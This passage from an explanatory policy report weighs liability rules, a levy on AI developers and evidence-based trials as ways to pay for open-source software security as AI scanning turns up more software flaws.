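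Liability would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue a company that loses their data after failing to follow reasonable security practices, with a law to define the minimum those practices must meet. They admit this would influence large companies more than small ones, which may not know the law or have enough money to pay. The proposal also would not cover attacks that shut down a service without exposing anyone's data.

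Liability would place responsibility on software companies, which create many of the flaws. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage or lost data without proving that the maker was careless. The rules do not cover a business's lost sales, and they exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. TNW notes that the Cyber Resilience Act also exempts foundations that support open-source projects from fines.

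The most serious problem with liability is that it can discourage companies from looking for flaws. A company that runs an AI scan may end up with a list of 2,000 known, unfixed bugs, which anyone suing it could use as evidence, while a competitor that never looked would have no such list. Lawmakers could protect companies that scan regularly and fix dangerous flaws by a set deadline, and treat a failure to look as carelessness.

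A levy on AI developers would raise cash from the companies whose models have increased the number of reports and may increase the number of attacks. The United States already taxes oil to help pay for spill cleanup. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $100 million a year, eight times the Linux Foundation's grants. Unlike credits, the cash could pay maintainers' salaries.

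The levy would be a poor way to punish those responsible for attacks, because it would be easiest to collect from American companies that sell access to closed models and monitor how customers use them. It would miss a foreign developer whose open-weight model criminals download for free. It could also raise the price of AI for defenders. A small levy on total sales to fund repairs still seems a reasonable way for companies that benefit from open-source software to help maintain it.

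Large companies can usually pay for their own security, so liability suits them better than subsidies do. Volunteer maintainers need money, and small organisations need someone to do the security work for them.

### Evidence that spending prevents attacks

There is little direct evidence that any of the new programmes has reduced successful attacks. Anthropic counts flaws and patches, DARPA counted results in a contest, and governments mostly publish budgets. Mosk compared firms with and without Mythos Preview and found more disclosed flaws but no change in the number that attackers exploited.

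Murphy and Stone cite a 2014 study by Kwon and Johnson, which found that American healthcare organisations did better when they invested voluntarily before an attack than when they waited until after one. But organisations that spend early may be better managed in other ways, so the spending may not explain the whole difference. Liability may also achieve less than this result suggests if voluntary spending works better than compulsory spending.

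Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that meet basic requirements, including installing important updates within 14 days. The British government says that organisations with these protections make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. This is encouraging because many attackers still rely on unpatched systems and weak passwords. But careful organisations are more likely to seek certification, so the scheme's own effect is probably smaller.

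A programme with more applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and compare those who received help with those who did not. If 5 per cent of towns suffered a break-in each year and the help halved that rate, a trial would need about 900 towns in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's local government programme would reach only 150 towns at the maximum grant. A trial of that size could instead measure how long known flaws stay open on each town's systems, since every town has patches to install but few suffer a break-in in any one year.
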